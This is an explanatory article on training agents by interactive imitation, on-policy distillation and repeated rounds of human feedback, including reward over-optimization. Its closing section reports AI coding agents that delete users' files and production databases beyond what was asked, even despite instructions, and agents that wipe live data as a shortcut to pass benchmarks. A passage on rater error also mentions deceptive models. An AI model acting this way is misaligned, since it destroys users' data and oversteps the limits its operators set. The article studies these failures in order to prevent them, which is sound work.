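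Now suppose the teacher treats 999 of 1,000 files alike and never edits the other one. A label on an ordinary file rules out only that file as the exception, so the student may have to ask about nearly all of them. The number of questions therefore depends on how much each answer reveals about other states. The eluder dimension is one measure of this, and it is small for the cutoff and large for the hidden exception.

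A teacher that samples its actions is harder to learn from, because one surprising label doesn't rule out a candidate. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) handles this case. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of questions in a sequence of $T$ states is at most

$$T_\epsilon + \frac{d \cdot \text{Reg}}{\epsilon^2}$$

for any chosen margin $\epsilon$. Here $d$ is the eluder dimension, and Reg is the regret of the procedure that predicts the expert's answers. $T_\epsilon$ counts the states where the expert's preference for its best action over the next best is smaller than $\epsilon$. In the version for imitation learning, the relevant near-ties are those that a good policy would encounter, not all those that the learner reaches by mistake.

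Near-ties are common in text. A teacher may give "fix" and "repair" almost equal probabilities, so a learner that queries the teacher whenever the best token is in doubt would use much of its query budget on harmless choices of wording. The same problem arises with whole turns when two searches would find the same file. Querying only when a choice is both uncertain and important for the result would make better use of the budget, but that requires some estimate of reward.

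Selective sampling also saves little when the teacher scores tokens, because the teacher has to process the whole run to score the last turn, and the same pass produces the scores for earlier turns. Querying the expert less often is mainly useful when the expert has to write responses.

### DAgger on coding agents

Li and colleagues tested full relabeling with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher and students of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training took five rounds of 512 tasks each. They tested runs where chance decided whether the student or the teacher acted at each turn, as described earlier, and runs that the student started and the teacher finished. The table shows the share of 466 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified that each agent resolved.

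| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on successful demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Relabeling, teacher finishes the run | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Relabeling, random choice at each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

On-policy distillation, which needed only scores, kept 76% of the gain that the best method, random mixing, made over the untrained student at 4B, and 84% at 8B. At the prices above, its labels would cost about a fifth as much. The 3.9-point difference between the two methods at 4B is fairly uncertain, since its standard error with 466 tasks is about 2.8 points if we treat the results as independent. But random mixing did best at both sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

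The comparison with SFT is fairer to demonstrations than the number of training runs may suggest. For SFT, the teacher attempted all 2,338 training tasks, and Li and colleagues kept the 684 runs that passed the tests. For relabeling, the teacher labeled up to 2,560 runs. If the runs were of similar length, the teacher wrote about the same amount for both methods, and relabeling scored 4.4 and 6.4 points higher. However, SFT used only 29% of the teacher's runs, and some of the discarded ones might have been useful.

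The teacher chose most of the actions in the runs that produced the training states, although Li and colleagues call this DAgger-style training. The teacher acted on every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second, and 60% in the other three. At 60%, the student makes the first five decisions by itself in only 1% of runs, whereas in deployment it makes every decision. DAgger's theorem requires the teacher's average share of turns to approach zero, so it can't explain these results.

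Having the teacher act often may help because a weak student makes little progress on its own. After about 3,000 training samples, both mixing methods resolved 20% of a 100-task subset, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation. Mixing also kept the student's text closer to what the teacher would write than SFT did. With SFT, the reverse KL per token on the student's own runs fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126. With either mixing method, it stayed near 0.10.

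### Paying for runs that the developer discards

Lauffer and colleagues had the student start each run and the teacher finish it, then kept only the corrected runs that passed the tests. Their 32-billion-parameter student initially resolved 31.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. After training on 3,000 full demonstrations, it resolved 36.0%. Training on an equal mix of 961 demonstrations and 961 corrected runs raised the rate to 39.0%, and adding about 1,000 more demonstrations raised it to 40.0%.

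Corrected runs were more useful than extra demonstrations, but counting only the usable ones understates their cost, because the developer also pays for those that fail. On the first set of training problems, 62.3% of the corrected runs passed. On a harder set, only 12% did, so the developer would pay the teacher to finish about eight runs for each usable one.

Besides filtering for success, the developers had to remove passing runs with long loops in which the agent repeated an action or kept reading files. These made up 8.5% of the runs with a 7-billion-parameter student. Training with them lowered the student's score on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, from 13.3% to 11%, while training without them raised it to 17%. The developers also had to exclude the student's own turns from the loss. Including those turns removed almost all of the benefit for the 32-billion-parameter student,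 which reached only 31.8%.

Teacher help seemed slightly more useful later in the run. With equal amounts of data, students reached 31.0% when the teacher took over in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% in turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% in turns 16 to 30. But the lowest and highest scores differ by only eight tasks out of 500.

Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's no-regret guarantee is not known to apply to their method. They collected the student's part of each run only once, so those histories became less typical of the student's behavior as training went on.

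### How many turns should the teacher write?

A teacher that takes over from a student doesn't need to finish the task. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compares short and full teacher continuations, and counts the cost of all the teacher's text, including discarded text. The researchers first trained each student on full demonstrations. They then had it attempt tasks from the same training set, interrupted it at a random turn, and let the teacher write one or more turns. Finally, they trained a new student on the demonstrations and continuations together.

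The three tasks were HotpotQA, in which an agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia; a set of 70 command-line tasks; and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Full continuations improved on the first student by 1.6 percentage points on HotpotQA, 8.2 on the command-line tasks and 4.0 on ALFWorld. The next table shows how much of each gain remained when the teacher stopped early, calculated from the reported differences.

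| Task | Longest allowed run | One turn | Two turns | Three turns | Five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 turns | 70% | 96% | 102% | not tested |
| Command line | 32 turns | −1% | not tested | 93% | not tested |
| ALFWorld | 50 turns | −15% | not tested | 4% | 55% |

A negative share means the new student did slightly worse than the first. These percentages are rough because some of the gains were small. On the command-line tasks, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between three turns and a full continuation runs from about −6 to +5 points.

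Single labels, the closest match to DAgger, did badly on the two longer tasks. The theory above doesn't predict this, because in it one label from each run counts as a full contribution and more labels from the same run add nothing. In practice, the later turns added useful data, and they added little to the teacher cost because the teacher had already read the history. On the command-line tasks, using three turns instead of one raised the total teacher cost by only 11% and improved the score by 7.8 points. Several turns in a row may also show the student how to complete a recovery that a single action only begins.

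The short continuations that kept most of the gain cost 14% less than full continuations on HotpotQA (two turns) and 22% less on the command line (three turns). The savings are this small because the totals include the original demonstrations, and because reading a long history is expensive even if the teacher then writes very little.

The savings were much larger when compared with collecting more demonstrations. On the command-line tasks, three-turn continuations beat the best student trained only on demonstrations by 5.4 points and cost 83% less. On HotpotQA, two-turn continuations gained 0.5 points and cost 20% less. On ALFWorld, full continuations gained 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance, and cost 5% less.

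Another way to save is to call the teacher only after the student fails. The developer lets the student finish, has the teacher continue failed runs from a random point, and keeps only the continuations that succeed. This reduced teacher costs by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld, while keeping about 70% and 65%, respectively, of the gain from continuing every run. Training on only the first three to five of the teacher's turns raised these shares to 91% and 100% at the same teacher cost. Those cutoffs were the best of several, picked using the test scores, so a developer should expect somewhat less. The method also requires a reliable automatic check of whether the student succeeded.

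Writing can even take less compute overall than scoring. In a separate ALFWorld comparison, a student trained on three-turn continuations solved 77.2% of tasks in unfamiliar homes after 0.67 GPU hours. On-policy distillation reached 72.2% after 0.70 hours and never got above 72.9%, even after 9.9 hours. Scores can't easily teach a student actions it almost never samples. This may matter more for this student, which has only 0.5 billion parameters, than for the one Thinking Machines trained. However, the comparison wasn't perfectly matched, because the first method also used extra demonstrations and retrained the student from its base model.

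### Choosing when the teacher steps in

So far, the teacher has taken over at random turns or on a fixed schedule. *UOPD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the teacher step in when it has low confidence in the student's proposed action. In a first test on ALFWorld, without any training, the student alone succeeded in about 14% of runs. Success rose to 16% when the teacher replaced one action at a random turn, and to 26% when it replaced one at a low-confidence turn.

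Zhang and colleagues derive an exact formula for the value of these replacements. Let $J(\pi_G)$ be the expected reward with the teacher's help and $J(\pi_S)$ the student's reward without it. Then

$$J(\pi_G) - J(\pi_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \in \text{interventions}} \left(Q^S_t(h_t, a^T_t) - Q^S_t(h_t, a^S_t)\right)\right]$$

where $h_t$ is the history, $a^T_t$ and $a^S_t$ are the teacher's and student's actions, and $Q^S$ is the expected reward if the *student* continues afterward. The recoverability constant instead assumes that the teacher continues. The two can lead to very different priorities. If our coding agent edits the wrong file, a teacher that takes over loses only 0.02 of the expected reward. But suppose the student would succeed 30% of the time after editing the right file and 5% after editing the wrong one. Correcting that single turn is then worth 0.25. A mistake that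 is harmless for the expert can still be a good place to spend a label.

The teacher's low confidence is only a rough guide to this value. The teacher may be unsure because the student made a serious mistake, because several actions are equally good, or because the history is too confusing for the teacher to help. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and gives the teacher's scores less weight when the gap between teacher and student is large.

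In training, UOPD scores every action the student proposes and replaces the ones with the lowest teacher confidence. The share of turns replaced starts at about 30% and falls to 5%. The student learns from the teacher's written actions on those turns and from the teacher's scores on the rest. The table compares 3-billion-parameter students trained with plain on-policy distillation, with UOPD, and with random interventions on UOPD's schedule. WebShop is a simulated online store where the agent has to find and buy a suitable product.

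| Training | ALFWorld, familiar homes | ALFWorld, new homes | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 88.1% | 85.3% | 66.9% |
| Random interventions | 88.3% | 83.8% | 64.6% |
| Low-confidence interventions | 90.0% | 88.8% | 69.3% |

Random interventions kept almost none of the improvement, and on two of the three tests they did worse than no interventions. UOPD needed 11.5% more training time than plain on-policy distillation on ALFWorld and 14.7% more on WebShop. The averages come from three evaluation seeds, which may not capture how much the results would vary across training runs.

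*Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a random rule instead of a fixed cutoff. The method, STI-OPD, estimates the average gap $s$ between the student and teacher over the tokens of a proposed turn, and the teacher takes over with probability $s/(1+s)$. In one ALFWorld task, $s$ for going to the microwave was 0.85 early in training and 0.23 later, so the chance of an intervention fell from 46% to 19% as the student improved. The random rule averaged 60.5% success over six kinds of ALFWorld task and a simulated science lab, compared with 56.2% for the best fixed cutoff.

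With the same total number of teacher interventions, STI-OPD averaged 57.2% on those seven tests, while a schedule that handed random turns to the teacher less and less often averaged 45.4%. Plain on-policy distillation averaged 38.2% in the main experiment. Measured against that score, the schedule's gain was about 38% of STI-OPD's. The methods differ in more than timing, because STI-OPD also reweights the teacher's tokens to match how often the student would write them. Without this step, its average in the main experiment fell from 60.5% to 53.7%.

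More help from the teacher can lower the student's success rate, even if the developer can afford it. When Zhang and colleagues had the teacher replace 50% of turns at first and 30% at the end, WebShop success fell from 69.3% to 59.4%, well below plain on-policy distillation. A student that trains with that much help may rarely see the situations it will face alone.

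## Does the theory cover repeated rounds of human feedback?

Human raters usually give preference labels, which rank two answers without giving the right one. Developers collect these labels in rounds, each time on answers from a recent model. This closely resembles DAgger, but DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to preference labels because it depends on knowing what the expert would have done.

### How the loop works

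Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on such comparisons. When developers repeat it, each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and raters pick the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, to the raters' choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model.
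4. The new model writes the answers for the next round.

Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, a rater picks the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

so equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

Anthropic described an early version of repeated human feedback in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), with roughly weekly updates. Each round trained a new model instead of continuing the old one. Crowdworkers clearly preferred these models to ones trained on a static dataset. Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023). Rounds can be much shorter in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), where the policy can change after every 64 choices, though a simulator makes those choices instead of people.

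Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) document a recent production loop in *CharacterFlywheel*. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta built 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters compared answers by how engaging they were and rewrote poor ones. The developers retrained the reward models as new batches came in, and tested versions on real users for a week at a time. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement.

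### Where the loop departs from DAgger

| | DAgger | Repeated human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the states? | The learner, with a shrinking share from the expert | Recent versions of the model |
| What is in a label? | The expert's action | The better of two answers |
| What does the developer fit to the labels? | The policy | The reward model |
| Where does the next policy come from? | The fit itself | Reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores |

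The loop does meet DAgger's requirement for on-policy states, and there is some evidence that this matters. Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint twice with reinforcement learning, once on conversations from the latest model and once on conversations from older versions. Users who engaged with the model from the first run used it 10.6% more. This may be partly because the newer conversations were closer to what users currently wanted to talk about.

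Reward models also go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained one on data up to September 2024. It predicted 72.5% of raters' choices in that month's batch of logged conversations, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. In live chats with raters, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, which is chance. A reward model trained on all the data up to December predicted 74% to 75% of choices in every batch of logged conversations, so adding the newer labels did not reduce accuracy on the older batches.

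The labels are where the guarantee breaks down. Let $r$ be the score that describes the raters' real preferences, $\hat r$ the reward model's score, $\pi^*$ the best available model, and $\hat\pi$ the model that does best under $\hat r$. Leaving out the prompt, the lost reward is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[r(y) - \hat r(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat\pi}\left[\hat r(y) - r(y)\right]$$

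The first term is how much the reward model underrates the best model's answers, and the second is how much it overrates the trained model's answers. New labels on the trained model's answers reveal the second error, but only after training has exploited it. They reveal the first error only if the trained model happens to write the good answers. DAgger doesn't have this problem, because the expert names the good action even if the learner would never try it.

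### Human edits as correction labels

Some raters do supply the right answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training in which annotators picked the better of two answers and could then improve it by editing it or asking the model to revise it.

When an annotator edits a model's response directly, only the first changed token is a correction label in DAgger's sense. Suppose the model writes 500 tokens and the annotator's first change is at token 200. The new token 200 is an expert action at a prefix the model wrote. After that, the prefix includes the annotator's words, so the rest is closer to an ordinary demonstration. The edit teaches the model to avoid its mistake at token 200, not to recover from it. In a long conversation, however, the model's earlier turns keep their mistakes, so editing a later turn can demonstrate recovery.

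The Llama 3 developers ranked the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third, which turns the correction back into preference labels. Fine-tuning directly on the edits would be closer to DAgger, but different annotators would probably edit the same answer differently, and the basic theorem assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

Edits also stay useful for longer than comparisons. In the *Llama 2* data, the share of comparisons that raters found nearly tied rose sharply as the model improved. If raters prefer one answer 90% of the time, a single choice carries about 0.53 bits of information about which answer that is. At 55%, it carries about 0.007 bits, so a developer needs some 70 times as many paid comparisons to learn as much. Even when two answers are equally good, an annotator who sees how to improve them can still write the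 improvement down.

### When comparisons are enough

In theory, a learner can imitate an expert interactively from preferences alone. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), the learner proposes two actions in a state it has reached and carries out one of them at random. As in selective sampling, it asks the expert which action is better only when the answer is in doubt.

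The expert prefers action $a$ to $b$ more often the larger $Q^E(s,a) - Q^E(s,b)$ is, where $Q^E$ is again the expected reward if the expert takes over after the action. The comparisons therefore contain a noisy version of AggreVaTe's cost labels. After $T$ runs with $A$ possible actions per step, the average loss relative to the expert is at most on the order of

$$H\sqrt{\frac{A\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{T}}$$

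where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of candidate preference functions. The full bound also subtracts a term for states where some action beats the expert's own choice, so the learner can outperform a flawed expert, as with AggreVaTe.

The theorem makes four assumptions about the expert:

- It judges an action by what would happen if it finished the task itself.
- Its choices are random in a known way, such as the Bradley–Terry formula.
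- Its preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- One of the candidate functions describes its preferences exactly.

Ordinary human feedback doesn't meet the first assumption, because raters usually compare finished answers. Asking raters about single tokens would fit the theorem but is infeasible. For 1,000-token answers, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an average loss of 0.1, the bound requires more than ten trillion runs.

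Comparing whole turns is more realistic, but it makes small mistakes hard to detect. In our running example, editing the wrong file lowers the teacher's chance of fixing the bug from 90% to 88%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an expert comparing a harmless first action with that edit would prefer the harmless one only 50.5% of the time. Distinguishing this from a coin toss with reasonable confidence would take about 40,000 comparisons, whereas one correction label would be enough. A real engineer would notice the wrong file much more reliably, but their choices would then not follow the assumed formula.

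### Answers that nobody has compared

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study what a fixed set of comparisons has to cover. They treat each answer as a single action and compare two ways of using the same labels. Offline methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Online methods fit a reward model to the comparisons and use it to score new answers from the language model, so they need no new human labels.

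DPO provably requires a reference model that covers every answer any candidate policy might write. Suppose the reference model writes only answers A and B, and the strength of the KL penalty, κ, is 0.1. DPO uses $\kappa\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ as the policy's score for answer $y$. If this score is 0.1 too low for both A and B, the policy gives them only $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the probability they should have. The other 63% can go to answer C, which no rater has seen. The loss stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the scores of A and B.

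Online methods compute the KL penalty on the model's own answers, so the penalty takes C into account if the model starts writing it. Their guarantee therefore requires coverage only of policies within a certain KL distance of the reference model. It also assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded and are accurate on average for the reference model's answers. Even then, the error can be very large for answers that the reference model rarely writes.

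Song and colleagues tested the idea by adding a KL penalty, computed on the model's own samples, to DPO. A 2.8-billion-parameter summarization model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5% without any new labels.

New human labels don't guarantee that the model will find better answers either. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) analyzes online DPO, which collects a new label on the current model's answers in every round. The paper constructs a task with two possible answers, in which the reference model almost never writes the better one. Its result allows the model to go about 134,000 rounds without writing the better answer when κ = 0.01, and about 36 billion when κ = 0.005. Raters never see the better answer during those rounds, even though every label is on-policy.

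Their solution, XPO, changes one line of the training objective. Each round compares an answer from the current model with one from the reference model. An exploration bonus then lowers the probability of the reference model's answers, which pushes the model to try something else. To get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, XPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to

$$\frac{C\ln|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2}$$

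where $C$ measures how well the best possible mixture of answers would cover all candidate policies. In the example with two answers, $C$ is at most 2, however rarely the reference model writes the good one.

This guarantee requires that one candidate policy be optimal, that the candidates' probabilities not differ too extremely from the reference model's, and that raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. It also requires that all randomness after the prompt come from the model's own choices, which rules out agents working with unpredictable tools. The bound as stated leaves out a factor of $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards. If raters prefer the best answer to the worst 95% of the time, that factor is about 130,000. The new objective is also not convex, so training may not find its optimum.

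### Why fit a reward model first?

A reward model can't contain more information about the raters than the comparisons it was trained on. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimizing it gives the same policy as training on the comparisons directly. The conditions are that reward models and policies can express exactly the same set of scoring functions, and that training finds the optimum in each case.

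In their summarization experiments, training models on their own samples helped anyway. Both approaches used the same comparisons, starting checkpoint and optimizer. Models trained on their own samples, ranked by a reward model, won 10 to 12 percentage points more often than models trained on the comparisons alone.

Swamy and colleagues argue that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one, so it takes fewer comparisons to learn a good judge. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for a simple judge. If this is right, the benefit should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested this in two ways:

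- With two-word summaries, where writing is easy, the benefit shrank to about 1 point at most.
- With a score based on how many words matched a hidden reference summary, where a judge has to know the reference, there was no benefit.

They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as a larger one. These results support the explanation, though they all come from summarization with fairly small models. With enough comparisons, the advantage should vanish, because the data would determine the best policy directly.

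The paper also questions the usual argument from DAgger, because learning to recover from mistakes seems pointless for a model that cannot go back and delete them. This objection is weaker for models that can correct themselves as they reason. The experiments explain the benefit of sampling within one round, but they don't show that a second round of human labels would help.

### When most raters prefer the wrong answer

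No-regret guarantees are relative to the raters' labels. Suppose a question has a confident wrong answer and a cautious right one, and 60% of raters prefer the wrong one. The reward model with the lowest expected loss predicts a 60% chance that a rater prefers the wrong answer. It has zero regret, although it scores the wrong answer higher.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the raters' mistake. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a 60% preference into a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With a KL penalty, the best policy is

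$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\kappa}$$

For κ = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that started by giving each answer half the time now gives the wrong one 98% of the time. If the new model becomes the reference for the next round, that share rises to 99.97%. Imitating the raters' favorite answers would have left the share at 60%.

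If each rater prefers the wrong answer 60% of the time, more labels would only make the estimate of that rate more precise. Requiring raters to agree can increase the share of wrong labels. If three raters judge independently and the developer keeps only unanimous choices, the wrong answer wins 77% of the remaining comparisons. Agreement helps when mistakes are random and most raters are right, but a model that deliberately deceives its raters can make the majority wrong more often.

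Raters may also disagree in ways that no score can represent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) avoids assuming that each answer has a score by giving each pair of answers its own preference probability.

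What developers ask raters matters just as much. Version 7 of Meta's character model scored 50.5% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, while the Llama model that Nie and colleagues give as its baseline scored 68.0%. Meta had mixed in general training data to preserve such skills, but the comparisons rewarded engaging conversation.

### Over-optimization across rounds

Even when raters are right, the reward model only approximates their judgments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising as training continues, while the raters' real preference for the answers rises at first and then often falls. Repeated rounds should help, because raters see the answers that the last reward model scored too highly.

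Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters, so they could measure the "true" reward directly. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models used to train it had 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts.

In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy moved far from its starting point, and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and no method the researchers tried eliminated over-optimization.

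Pooling the comparisons from all rounds, the nearest equivalent of DAgger's aggregation, gave the best results. But by round four, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the newest batch. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all rounds to make a dataset the size of the newest batch, the policy did only slightly better than with the newest batch alone. So pooling seems to have helped mainly by providing more data, not by keeping a record of earlier policies' mistakes. In DAgger, the old data also stops the learner from alternating between bad policies.

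The starting point of each round also mattered, and restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average true reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four, because the policy couldn't recover from earlier over-optimization. Averaging the weights of the old and new policies helped in most runs, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Llama 3's developers used all past comparisons to train the reward model but only the latest batches for DPO.

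Repeated rounds of feedback are not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem by which repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the policy changes only a little when the reward model does. The requirement on the policy resembles Cheng and Boots' condition for the last learner in DAgger, and RLHF can easily violate it. At the KL penalty used in these experiments, κ = 0.0001, raising one response's score by 0.001 relative to another's would multiply the optimal policy's odds of choosing it over the other by about 22,000.

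Larger feedback loops also show diminishing returns. *FLOORA* (2026), a model for architectural design, collected expert feedback over several rounds. Its developers retrained it on growing subsets of the data, from the first 1,500 examples to all 9,000. Performance generally improved with more data, but the gains shrank. Later examples came from better models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from that of more rounds.

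Over-optimization can return after many successful rounds. Nie and colleagues used two reward models to compare each version of their character model with the previous one. The reward model trained on user conversations gave version 12 a win rate of 70.7%, well above the usual 50% to 65%. The one trained on internal conversations gave it only 43.7%. In the live test, use among engaged users fell by 2.9%. The developers then treated any win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning sign. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement began to rise again.

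## What label can correct an action that cannot be undone?

Suppose our coding agent runs a command at turn 20 that deletes the only copy of a customer database. DAgger still collects a label for that turn. In the state just before the command, a competent teacher would make a backup or ask the owner, and that label is correct and useful. But the label enters the dataset after the run, when the database is gone. From turn 21 on, the teacher can only limit the damage, for example by stopping all writes to the disk and telling the owner what happened.

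If the bug fix requires the lost data, labels after turn 20 cannot affect the task's reward. The expected reward is zero whatever the agent does next, so $V^E(s) - Q^E(s,a)$ is zero for every later action, and the performance difference lemma assigns the entire loss to turn 20. The owner would care a great deal whether the agent reported the deletion or kept writing to the disk, but a reward of 1 for a working fix doesn't measure this.

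### What a deletion does to the bound

The deletion affects DAgger's bound in the same way as the car driving off the cliff. It can eliminate the entire reward, so μ takes its largest possible value, and the bound is no better than behavior cloning's at the same error rate.

A pass/fail reward understates the damage the agent can do. If the fix is worth 1 point and the database is worth 1,000, then μ is about 1,000, compared with 0.02 when the worst mistake is editing the wrong file. With one label per run, the number of runs needed for a given guarantee is proportional to μ, so it rises by a factor of about 50,000.

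A developer also needs about 30,000 test runs without a deletion to be 95% confident that a student deletes the data in fewer than one run in 10,000.

### A loss that ignores the stakes

The command `rm -rf ~/build` deletes one folder, while `rm -rf ~ /build`, with one extra space, deletes the user's whole home directory. DAgger counts the extra space as one error, the same as writing "repair" instead of "fix" in a comment.

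The KL divergence can even be larger for the mistake in the comment's wording than for the fatal space. Suppose the teacher gives the space a probability of one in a million and the student gives it 1%. For the comment, the teacher gives "fix" 90% and "repair" 10%, and the student gives each 50%.

| | Fatal space | Choice of word |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Reverse KL | 0.08 | 0.51 |

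The choice of word contributes more to the loss in both directions, even though this student would wipe the home directory one time in 100 when it wrote the command.

Cost labels such as AggreVaTe's would rank mistakes by severity, but getting one usually requires trying the action, which a developer would not want to do when the action deletes a database. Ross and Bagnell also allow the expert to state the cost directly, and they suggest that even a crude estimate may help. A developer could apply this by giving extra weight to any turn in which the agent deletes or overwrites something.

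### Words can be taken back

A model that makes a mistake in a math problem can still write that it was wrong, so the start of that correction is a correct label for the token right after the mistake.

Text becomes irreversible when something outside the model acts on it, such as when a shell runs the command, a grader reads the final answer, or a customer opens the email. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the example of a sales representative who writes to potential clients and can't restart a relationship that has gone wrong.

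The Tom's Hardware article *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a Claude agent that deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes, then wrote, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." That admission is a good label for what to say after a deletion, but it doesn't restore the files.

### The GPT-5.6 deletions of July 2026

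In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the model correctly completed a task for one of them, Joey Kudish, and then began a cleanup he had not requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a second agent, which started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered them from backups. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that other developers saw the model delete entire production databases.

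OpenAI investigated a handful of the reports. Willison (2026) quotes the explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The deletions most often happened when users had given the model full access, with no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the agent can touch) and no automatic review of its actions. The model tried to point HOME, the variable that stores the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

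Before release, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the rates of destructive behavior in OpenAI's internal simulations as 0.019% for GPT-5.6 and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. If these are rates per run, a million runs would include about 190 destructive ones with GPT-5.6 and 30 with GPT-5.5. A difference of that size barely changes an average error rate.

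The HOME mistake also suggests that a teacher might fail to give the right label at the last moment. By the time of the cleanup, the agent's history indicates that HOME is a temporary folder. A teacher that reads this history might believe it and approve the deletion, much as teachers in earlier experiments adopted the student's reasoning. A correction would be easier at the turn where the agent first reuses the name HOME, but nothing has gone wrong yet, so a method that looks for harmful mistakes could miss that turn.

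Kudish's backups turned a permanent loss into a delay. μ therefore depends on the environment as well as the command, and a developer can lower it without any training. But the protection has to stay in place. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects user reports about coding agents. In one, Codex deleted a project directory four times in a session despite instructions not to delete. In another, the Codex sandbox on macOS blocked common testing tools, which pushed users to turn off all the safety features.

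### What a sandbox has to reproduce

In a sandbox that resets, a student can delete the database as often as training requires. After every run, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, restores any files that the agent changed or deleted. A thousand deletions in such an environment would produce a thousand labels for the turn before a deletion, whereas collecting each of those labels in production would mean destroying a database.

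DAgger's theorem compares the expert and the learner in the same environment, so a sandbox has to match the real environment in four ways for its labels to be right in deployment.

If every practice database has "test" in its name, the student may learn to rely on the name instead of checking for backups. An agent can mistake a production database for a test one. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 did this and destroyed the database, and that backups restored only part of the data.

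A teacher that knows the data is fake may reasonably approve deleting it, so the teacher's labels are useful only if it chooses them as though the data were real.

Resetting the environment restores deleted files for the next run, but the current run still has to count as a failure. Otherwise an agent can earn full marks by taking a destructive shortcut. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on infrastructure repairs, found agents that deleted live data from a database replica or wiped a server to force it to rejoin its cluster. Reviewers flagged three destructive file operations in the logs of 515 trials, but the review was incomplete, so three in 515 is not a failure rate.

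If a hazard appears in one task in 10,000, a training set of 2,500 runs has only a 22% chance of including it, so developers have to plant hazards deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes an example. Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's own edits, so OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. Training in a sandbox this way makes a dangerous situation common and harmless, though the model receives a reward rather than a correction label.

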